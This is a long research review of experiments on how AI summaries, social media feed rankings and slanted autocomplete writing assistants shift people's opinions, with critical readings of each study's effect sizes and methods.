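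Sycophancy had a separate, smaller effect. Flattery contains no information about voting systems, so this part of the change came from tone rather than argument. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the flattery.

People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slant, while those who held a "machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are more objective or accurate than people, were more susceptible. A person may trust AI because she uses it often and knows where it goes wrong, or because she assumes that a machine has no agenda. She would be more susceptible to a slanted answer in the second case. That might explain why the two experiments' results differ, as might the fact that Xu and colleagues asked about trust only afterwards.

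### Summaries before and after customer reviews

The people in these experiments did not have to read the underlying sources in full, but Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had participants read both a summary and a set of reviews. They asked 278 Americans to judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags as purchases for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

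The researchers edited real Amazon summaries by hand so that the positive and negative versions covered the same features. The reviews were also either positive or negative. Each participant saw summaries and reviews that agreed for two products and conflicted for the other two.

On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction. The shift was about 0.9 points when people read the summary before the reviews and about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second.

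Wang and colleagues conclude that order mattered most, that people anchored on whichever source they saw first, and that only user reviews could displace an earlier impression. The last claim is slightly too strong, because summaries still influenced people who had already read the reviews, though less than half as much as they influenced people who hadn't. Anchoring also doesn't explain why the reviews had just as much influence when people read them second. A simpler explanation is that four full reviews give people detailed reasons and a summary gives them few, so the summary has the most influence before people have read the reviews.

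The conflicting cases support this explanation. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the effect of the reviews grew by 0.67 points and that of the summary by only 0.08. Conflicting summaries left attitudes unchanged in 46% of cases, compared with 23% for conflicting reviews. But the experiment required everyone to read the reviews, and a shopper who reads only the summary won't see the reviews that would correct it.

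Most of the summaries' influence came from the negative ones. Among people who read the summary first, a negative one lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points and a positive one raised them by about 0.3. The seller's description had probably made each product look good already, which left attitudes more room to fall than to rise.

Participants seem to have underrated the summaries. They ranked the reviews as the most helpful source and the summaries about level with the seller's description. They ranked the summary above the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had influenced them more than the reviews in about 28%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and their breakdown of the mismatches is hard to reconcile with those totals, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Helpfulness is also not quite the same as influence, since a blunt warning about a camera can put someone off buying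 it even if she learned more from the reviews.

### Whether real summaries are slanted

Researchers deliberately slanted the material in these experiments, so how far the results apply to everyday summaries depends on how much those summaries differ from their sources.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases, which the researchers call a framing change.

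Most of these changes made the text more neutral. Of the 21.9 percentage points, 13.9 come from positive or negative sources with neutral summaries, 6.6 from neutral sources with positive or negative summaries, and only 1.5 from summaries that turned positive into negative or the reverse. A change is not always a distortion. One reviewer praised a tablet, complained about its storage and said they were returning it. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the negative label seems fair because the reviewer was returning the tablet.

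The four models were GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models, all far behind current ones. Phi-3-mini changed the framing of 34.5% of the product reviews, compared with about 15% for each of the others. Telling the model with the lowest rate to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment changed its rate by less than one percentage point.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a later version of the study, which used six models and found framing changes in 26.5% of cases. In its test with 70 people, those who read the original reviews said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, and those who read AI summaries in 84%. The university describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms. The researchers had picked examples with extreme framing changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version, only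 1.4% to 2.2% of the product review summaries changed in that way, so the experiment shows the effect of unusually distorted summaries, not typical ones.

Newer products do better on political news. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, collected in February and March 2026 using the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. A language model rated the political slant of each article and summary. About 31% of the slanted articles received less slanted summaries, and about 95% of the neutral articles received neutral ones. On average, the article fully supported 83% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%.

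This conflicts less with the 2025 results than it appears to, since the older models also moved texts towards neutral more often than away from it. Some of the reduction in slant may be measurement error. The rating model matched human judgments of ideology 80% of the time, and when it wrongly labels an article as slanted, it may well correctly label the summary as neutral.

Making individual articles more neutral can still tilt the overall picture. The browsers removed a favourable stance towards Republicans from 41% of the articles that had one, but an unfavourable stance from only 23%. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect differences in how the original articles express praise and criticism. Even so, someone who reads only the summaries will see a larger share of the criticism of Republicans than of the praise.

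The audit measured changes in text, not in readers' opinions, and each summary covered a single article. A summary above search results has to combine sources that disagree. A model could summarize each source accurately on its own and still write a combined summary that mentions only one side, as the summaries in Xu and colleagues' experiment did.

Summaries of customer reviews seem to slant more consistently. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. Part of this gap may arise because a few unhappy guests lower the reviews' average even when "most guests were happy" is an accurate summary. This explanation works less well for poorly rated hotels, and the gap was widest at around 2.5 to 3 stars.

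A slant like this can arise without anyone intending it. Amazon's system bases each summary on reviews that mention common themes. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, found that fake reviews resemble one another and are more positive than genuine ones, so they count for more in the summary than in the average star rating. Products more likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries relative to their ratings. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of those products rose by around 20%, while those of products sold by Amazon itself fell by around 10%. Amazon did not introduce the feature as a randomised experiment, so other changes in the market may have contributed. But the pattern in the summaries disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost sellers more, which makes Zhai and Ching's explanation more plausible.

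## Social media feeds reordered for days or weeks

Participants in the search and summary experiments read about one topic for a few minutes, mostly on pages that researchers had built. Social media feeds are a harder test of ambient suggestion because people scroll through them for their own reasons, see political posts among jokes and holiday photos, and also watch television and talk to friends. Several research groups have changed real users' feeds for one week to six months and then asked about their political views. Some changes to feeds on X, formerly Twitter, moved users' opinions slightly, but none of the changes to Facebook or Instagram feeds in 2020 had a detectable effect.

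### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the research. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

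About three quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological feed, so the design contains two experiments. Comparing people who switched feeds with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

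Turning the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction. About 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who left it off, a difference of 5.5 percentage points before rounding. The share with an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points. People also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their average score on this measure, where each person could score 0, a third, two thirds or 1, rose by 0.047.

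These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question and 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities. An index of all the questions on policy and current events is more reliable, partly because it doesn't depend on which answers happened to shift most. It rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21.

People moved towards conservative positions on particular issues, but the algorithm had no detectable effect on partisanship or on *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one). The combined measure of the two changed by −0.004 standard deviations.

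The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The algorithm also showed Democrats more conservative posts (9.3% of the political posts in their feeds, compared with 5.4% in the chronological feed), but their views barely changed. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on separate research suggesting that the algorithm promotes posts that clash with users' values because people reply to them. If so, some posts reach people because they provoke arguments, which would help explain why seeing more of them doesn't persuade people.

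### Why switching it off changed nothing

Turning the algorithm off did not move people back. The index of political attitudes changed by only 0.017 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. This estimate is more precise than the one for turning the algorithm on, because the group was three times as large. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of 0.12.

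Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry largely to the accounts people follow. Someone sees posts by conservative activists in the algorithmic feed and follows a few of the activists. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she still sees their posts because she follows them.

Data from people's accounts support the first half of this explanation. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, about 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed. Posts from conservative accounts would also have made up a larger share of the switchers' chronological feeds, by 9 percentage points, or 60%. No such difference existed before the experiment. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on which accounts people followed.

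The second half is an inference, because the researchers didn't turn the algorithm on for anyone and then off again. They observed the lack of reversal in people who had used the algorithm before the study began. Those people might differ from the ones who had chosen a chronological feed, who were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute. Opinions might also last without new posts to support them, so someone who has decided that the investigations are unfair may keep thinking so whatever her feed shows.

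After seven weeks, new users of the algorithm had apparently caught up with long-standing ones, which suggests that much of the shift happens early. Among people who had turned the algorithm on, 40.9% viewed Zelensky unfavourably, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along and 33.4% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Average scores for policy priorities showed the same pattern, at 42.5, 43.3 and 37.8 out of 100 respectively. This is only suggestive, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves.

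The algorithm changed which posts people saw as well as their order, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement. In the first 100 posts, news organisations supplied 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal ones from 32.0% to 33.0%. The opinion shift followed a fairly small change in political balance and a much larger change in sources.

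### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered its output in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a preprint of work that appeared in *Science* in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their X feed as it loaded. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three of the study's ten days to record a baseline.

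Each time a participant loaded the feed, the extension sent a batch of about 35 posts to the researchers' server. A small classifier picked out the political ones, and the language model GPT-3.5 then checked the text of each for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
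- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other side
- dismissal of facts that favour the other side

A post scored one point for each attitude it expressed, and the researchers treated posts that scored four or more as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

In an experiment with 727 people, the extension moved each hostile post down the feed by its position × its score × 10 places, so a post in third place with a score of 4 would fall 120 places. People could still scroll down to these posts, but they saw 91% fewer of them than a control group with an unaltered feed. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, which raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%.

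The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the reduction and 0.17 to 4.79 for the increase). But feelings shifted as predicted in two separate experiments, which is better evidence than either result alone.

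The results probably don't come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted longer than a day.

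Reducing exposure involved only reordering posts, but moving a post down 120 places effectively hid it from most readers. As with search results, the ranking probably worked by changing what people read.

### Five new rankings for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to an unchanged feed or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100.

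The reductions were statistically significant for two of the five alternatives. One moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down, and the other added articles from credible news outlets with varied politics. Moving constructive posts up without moving hostile ones down had no clear effect. On average, the changes also did not affect people's knowledge of the news, their empathy for the other side or their support for partisan violence.

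Stray and colleagues call their 1.5-point effect similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. However, the 2.1 points were a rise in warmth towards the other party alone, while part of the 1.5 came from people feeling cooler towards their own. Warmth towards the other party therefore rose by less than 1.5 points in Stray and colleagues' experiment, a smaller effect even though it ran longer. Differences in samples and methods may explain some of this gap. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people with enough politics in their feeds, and told them to use X daily from a computer. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Even so, their result gives no sign that a small weekly effect keeps accumulating for months.

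The average effect barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than if they had run a single test. However, the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, which gives some support for a real effect.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a set of experiments during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political knowledge, affective polarisation and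 polarisation on issues did not change significantly.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, lowered the feed ranking of everything posted by friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among 23,377 users, these sources supplied 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. None of eight attitude measures changed detectably. Treated users partly compensated for the change, since they were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

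Another experiment removed reshared posts. Its only significant result was that people knew less about the news, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

The newest paper in the series, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026), tested the removal of posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an account by a misinformation researcher, reports that the team did this for half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of ten outcomes on either platform changed, including belief in false claims. The researcher also points out that the change was small, removing about three of the 250 posts a person viewed each day on Facebook.

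### Explaining the difference

The table puts the experiments side by side.

| Source | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 7 weeks | 0.12 d towards conservative positions, none detected on partisanship |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts (X) | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |
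| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts (X) | 7 days | 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 points narrower |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded sources (Facebook) | 3 months | None detected |
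| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Fewer untrustworthy sources (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | None detected |

Whether an experiment added something to people's feeds or took it away explains part of the pattern. Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when they turned an algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues found none when they did the same on X. The other Meta experiments also took material away from people who had already used the platform, in many cases for years. Nyhan and colleagues say that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them, and that they avoided adding it for ethical reasons. But this difference can't explain the whole pattern, because Piccardi and colleagues also removed posts and did change people's feelings.

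The amount of relevant material probably matters more, which would mean that X differs from Facebook mainly because it shows people more politics. Roughly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. Nyhan and colleagues changed a large share of people's feeds, but this removed only about 1.2 uncivil posts a day. Participants in the X extension study viewed 158 posts a day on average, so cutting hostile posts by 91% would remove about 15. Hostile and uncivil posts are not quite the same, but the difference is more than tenfold. The preferences of X's owner may also matter, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, since they can affect what the algorithm promotes.

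A study can also miss a shift because of the outcome it measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current issues but not in partisanship or affective polarisation, and affective polarisation was a main outcome in the Meta studies. Nyhan and colleagues asked about issues, but they scored how consistently people's positions matched their own ideology. If everyone became slightly more conservative, conservatives would score higher and liberals lower, and the average might not move. This scoring would hide less of a shift like the one on X, which seems to have been mostly on one side.

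The results also conflict less sharply than the headlines suggest. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effects on political attitudes on X were between 0.08 and 0.12. However, seven of Nyhan and colleagues' eight estimates were no larger than 0.03, so their best guess is clearly smaller than the effects on X.

The timing of the Meta experiments is a weaker explanation, because the experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues also took place during a presidential campaign, in 2024. The last months of a campaign do seem a bad time to change political attitudes, which Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers on the Meta project, described to Stanford GSB as "very sticky".

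Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes during Facebook's 2020 chronological feed experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. The control group was therefore using an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Turning off Facebook's ordinary algorithm might have had a different effect, though the estimate doesn't show that attitudes would have changed.

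### Immediate reactions and lasting views

Field experiments can show whether an immediate reaction lasts in everyday life. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users how they felt about each political side after reading individual posts. Posts chosen by the platform's algorithm left them with a worse view of the other side than posts from a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues measured general feelings weeks or months into their experiment and found no such difference. The results may differ because the platforms do, but a reaction to one post can also fade or be diluted by everything else a person sees.

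Malhotra notes that when an experiment makes people's feeds less engaging, they spend the time elsewhere, perhaps on cable television or another forum with the same kind of content. Participants in a laboratory experiment with a fixed set of pages can't do this. They also usually know less about the topic than X users knew about Trump. In the search experiments, a biased ranking moved votes between unfamiliar candidates by about 19 percentage points, while seven weeks of X's algorithm moved views on familiar issues by about 5 to 7.

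Field experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so they can miss effects that appear only when a platform changes everyone's feed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to read. If a platform ranked outrage lower for everyone, politicians and journalists might post less of it. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have a larger effect for that reason. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to study a whole debate and found that a chronological feed made it less segregated, even though the X experiment had detected no change in individual users' polarisation. This result comes from a model,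 and a less segregated debate does not show that anyone's beliefs changed.

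## Writing assistants that complete sentences with a slant

Rankings, summaries and feeds affect what people read, and a writing assistant that finishes people's sentences also affects what they write. If the resident types "I think the charge" in a message to her neighbour and accepts the suggestion "will be good for the city", she sends the assistant's opinion under her own name. Several experiments have tested whether people come to believe the opinions they write this way.

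### The first experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock discussion site about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, another third had an assistant that suggested text saying social media is good, and the rest had one that suggested text saying it is bad. Both assistants used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant began typing a continuation, usually two sentences long, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

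The researchers steered the model by adding hidden instructions to the writer's text. An instruction at the start was not enough, because when writers argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions supported that side too. The researchers therefore repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended view.

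Independent judges then labelled every sentence in the replies. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences, and people with the positive assistant were "2.04 times more likely" to do so. The 2.04 comes from a logistic regression, so it is presumably an odds ratio, which would mean a rise to about 44%. Overall, the slant of the replies shifted by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5).

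The assistants shifted people's opinions less than half as much as they shifted their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, an effect size (d) of 0.22. The negative assistant moved opinions the other way, with a d of 0.19. Since the two assistants had opposite effects, having an assistant can't by itself explain the result.

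The fastest writers' replies were the most slanted, so some people probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But the replies of people who spent four to six minutes on the task also leaned towards the assistant's side. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and about one in four participants accepted none. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the team repeated the experiment on another topic and again found that the assistants swayed people.

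Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because asking beforehand might have made people feel committed to their first answer. The recalled opinions differed between the groups by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one. This weakens any analysis of whether the assistant agreed with the writer to begin with, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

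### Completions compared with a list

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. The final survey also asked about unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

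People who received the completions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, or up to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, which is plausible, d would be about 0.4, roughly twice the effect in the 2023 experiment.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task, which rules out faulty recollection. People who wrote with slanted completions from GPT-4 moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, and people who wrote alone did not.

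The study also suggests that completions can shift views on familiar questions, since many Americans will have had a view on the death penalty before taking part. Biased search rankings had much smaller effects when people already knew the candidates well. However, the shift was averaged over four issues, so it could have been large for fracking and small for the death penalty.

About 30% of the participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This group was self-selected, but in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that also happened here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the assistant's position, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would tend to underestimate their shift. It is less certain that they moved by the full half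 point, because Williams-Ceci's statement that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants would also fit a smaller change.

Another group in the first experiment read a static list of the AI's arguments for standardised testing, then wrote without an assistant. This group provides the closest comparison between receiving completions and reading the same case. Their opinions moved less than those of people who received completions. If the arguments alone were responsible for the shift, both groups' opinions should have moved by about the same amount. The gap therefore resembles a placement effect, because the content was similar and the delivery differed.

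The delivery differed in several ways, though. Completions appeared repeatedly, one at a time, while writers were deciding what to say, and they continued the writers' own sentences. People who read the list saw the arguments once and then had to write an essay from their own thoughts, which may have reminded them of their original views before the survey. The experiment can't show whether timing, repetition, the fit with the writer's words or the act of writing made the difference.

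A list is also a poor substitute for a chatbot. If the resident opposes the congestion charge because she can't afford it, a list of arguments about clean air and traffic doesn't address her reason. A chatbot could ask why she objects, drop the points she doesn't care about and respond to the cost. The comparison shows that completions can be more persuasive than a fixed list of arguments, but not whether they can be more persuasive than arguments tailored to the person. Completions also adapt to what someone has just written, which makes them more like a chatbot than the list is. A direct test would present the same arguments as completions, as a list and in a conversation, and give people about as long with each.

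### Low awareness and failed warnings

Most people didn't regard the slanted suggestions as slanted. In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of the people who shared the assistant's opinion said they weren't, as did only 30% of those who disagreed with it. In the 2026 experiments, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. The question probably understates how many people noticed the slant, because it combines two judgments and someone who found the suggestions sensible but one-sided had no good answer.

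A minority of people said the assistant had influenced them. In 2023, 34% of those who agreed with it and about 20% of those who didn't said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. Many of those who denied being influenced could have been right, because the positive assistant led only about 10 in 100 more people to give the positive answer in the survey. An average shift shows that the assistant changed some people's opinions, but not whose.

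Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that telling people about the bias would protect them. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others straight after it, but neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift.

This contrasts with the search experiments, where banners and labels that named the favoured candidate reduced the shift. Those warnings stayed on the screen, the labels marked particular search results, and readers could open a page from the other side. Science News compares the writing experiment's warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A writer can't tell from such a notice which way to correct. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would need to appear alongside the suggestions to be effective.

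Warnings also worked on a different kind of task in the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where participants used the colour of cells in tissue samples to judge whether patients had a disease. They classified 60 samples, with AI recommendations in most groups, and then 25 without help. Warning people that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. Unlike someone writing about felons' voting rights, these participants had a rule for telling sick patients from healthy ones and could check each recommendation against the picture.

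The debriefing's failure doesn't necessarily mean that people were irrational. In one example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A person who finds that argument convincing has no reason to drop it just because the assistant offered only one side. She does have a reason to look for the opposing case, which the experiment didn't supply.

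### How writers might persuade themselves

Williams-Ceci offers three explanations for the shift, all from older research on how people's behaviour affects their attitudes:

- *Cognitive dissonance*: a writer who has argued for something she doesn't believe feels uncomfortable and adjusts her stated opinion to match.
- *Self-perception*: she had no firm opinion, and works out what she thinks from what she has written.
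- *Biased scanning*: the suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind, so those are the ones she remembers when the survey asks.

A simpler possibility is that the arguments convinced people. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because the replies leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and being convinced should take time. This is weak evidence, because the replies contained accepted suggestions, which were slanted from the start, so the slant of each sentence doesn't show how the writer's opinion developed. The smaller effect of the static list is better evidence that something besides the arguments influenced people.

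Dissonance and self-perception both require the writer to have produced slanted text, but they could still apply to people who accepted no suggestions, because a suggestion can change what people write in their own words. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played back each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking at each point.

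Suggestions interrupted many writers while they were working out what to say. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Judging whether they agreed with a suggested sentence was easier than writing one, and it took little for them to agree. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote about the same subject in their own words, sometimes to argue against it. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, although they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

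Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their reply were about four times as high, and the odds that it appeared in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. These figures partly reflect influence in the opposite direction, because the assistant continued whatever people were already writing about. The random assignment gives firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their replies to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, though this comparison includes text they accepted from the assistant.

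Based on both studies, Bhat and colleagues suggest that writers persuade themselves. Earlier research found that people are more influenced by arguments they produce or elaborate on than by other people's arguments, especially when they feel free to choose. A writer who accepts a sentence about loneliness and adds a story about her sister has made the argument partly her own. This would explain why completions had more effect than the list. But the analysis links suggestions to the topics people wrote about and doesn't test whether those who elaborated more also changed their opinions more.

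The three explanations make different predictions. Dissonance should produce the largest shifts in people who began with the opposite opinion, and self-perception in people who began with almost no opinion. The second experiment recorded opinions weeks in advance, so its data could help test these two predictions. If biased scanning causes the shift, asking people to list arguments for the other side just before the survey should shrink it.

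The failed debriefing is slight evidence for biased scanning. A writer who learns that the assistant was biased has an excuse for what she wrote, which ought to ease any discomfort and make the text a poorer guide to her real opinion. An excuse wouldn't weaken biased scanning, because the arguments stay in her mind either way. The failure would be better evidence if writers didn't feel so strongly that the text was theirs, since someone who believes she chose every word may not think she needs an excuse.

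### Gender stereotypes in job evaluations

Completions can also describe a person without stating an opinion on any issue. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) used them to try to counter a stereotype. They showed 672 Americans equally strong résumés from Jennifer and John, two applicants for a financial analyst job, then removed the résumés and asked for a 150-word evaluation of each applicant. An assistant based on GPT-4o suggested short phrases, which were always neutral for John. For Jennifer, they were either neutral or described her as warm ("social, friendly and approachable") or competent ("confident in financial analysis").

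The suggestions changed people's wording more consistently than their impressions of Jennifer. People accepted 73% of the suggestions about her, and those shown phrases describing her as competent used more words about competence and fewer about warmth. They rated her about 0.4 points less warm on a seven-point scale than people shown neutral suggestions did. They did not rate her as more of a leader, and the evidence that they rated her as more skilled was weak. They were also less likely to say they would enjoy working with her, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a possible backlash against a woman who doesn't fit the stereotype.

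| Suggestions for Jennifer | Would hire Jennifer | Salary offered to Jennifer | Salary offered to John | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.5% | $64,132 | $65,116 | $984 |
| Warm | 39.7% | $64,174 | $64,845 | $671 |
| Competent | 44.6% | $64,446 | $64,802 | $356 |

The paper's summary is more positive than these numbers. It reports that people who saw the competent phrases chose Jennifer as leader and offered her a higher salary. More people trusted her to lead a difficult project after seeing competent phrases than after seeing warm ones (98 compared with 75), but not reliably more than after seeing neutral ones. Liu and colleagues say that the competent phrases eliminated the salary gap, because the remaining $356 was not statistically significant. That doesn't show that the phrases reduced the gap. It was $628 smaller than with neutral phrases, but the reported test results imply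 a standard error of about $450 for that difference, so chance could easily explain it. The gap was also smaller with warm phrases, which doesn't fit the idea that describing Jennifer as competent raised her pay.

Hiring choices did not change detectably either. The difference was about 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −6 to 12), so the experiment could have missed an effect that would matter to real applicants. People who saw or accepted more suggestions were not consistently more likely to hire Jennifer or pay her more.

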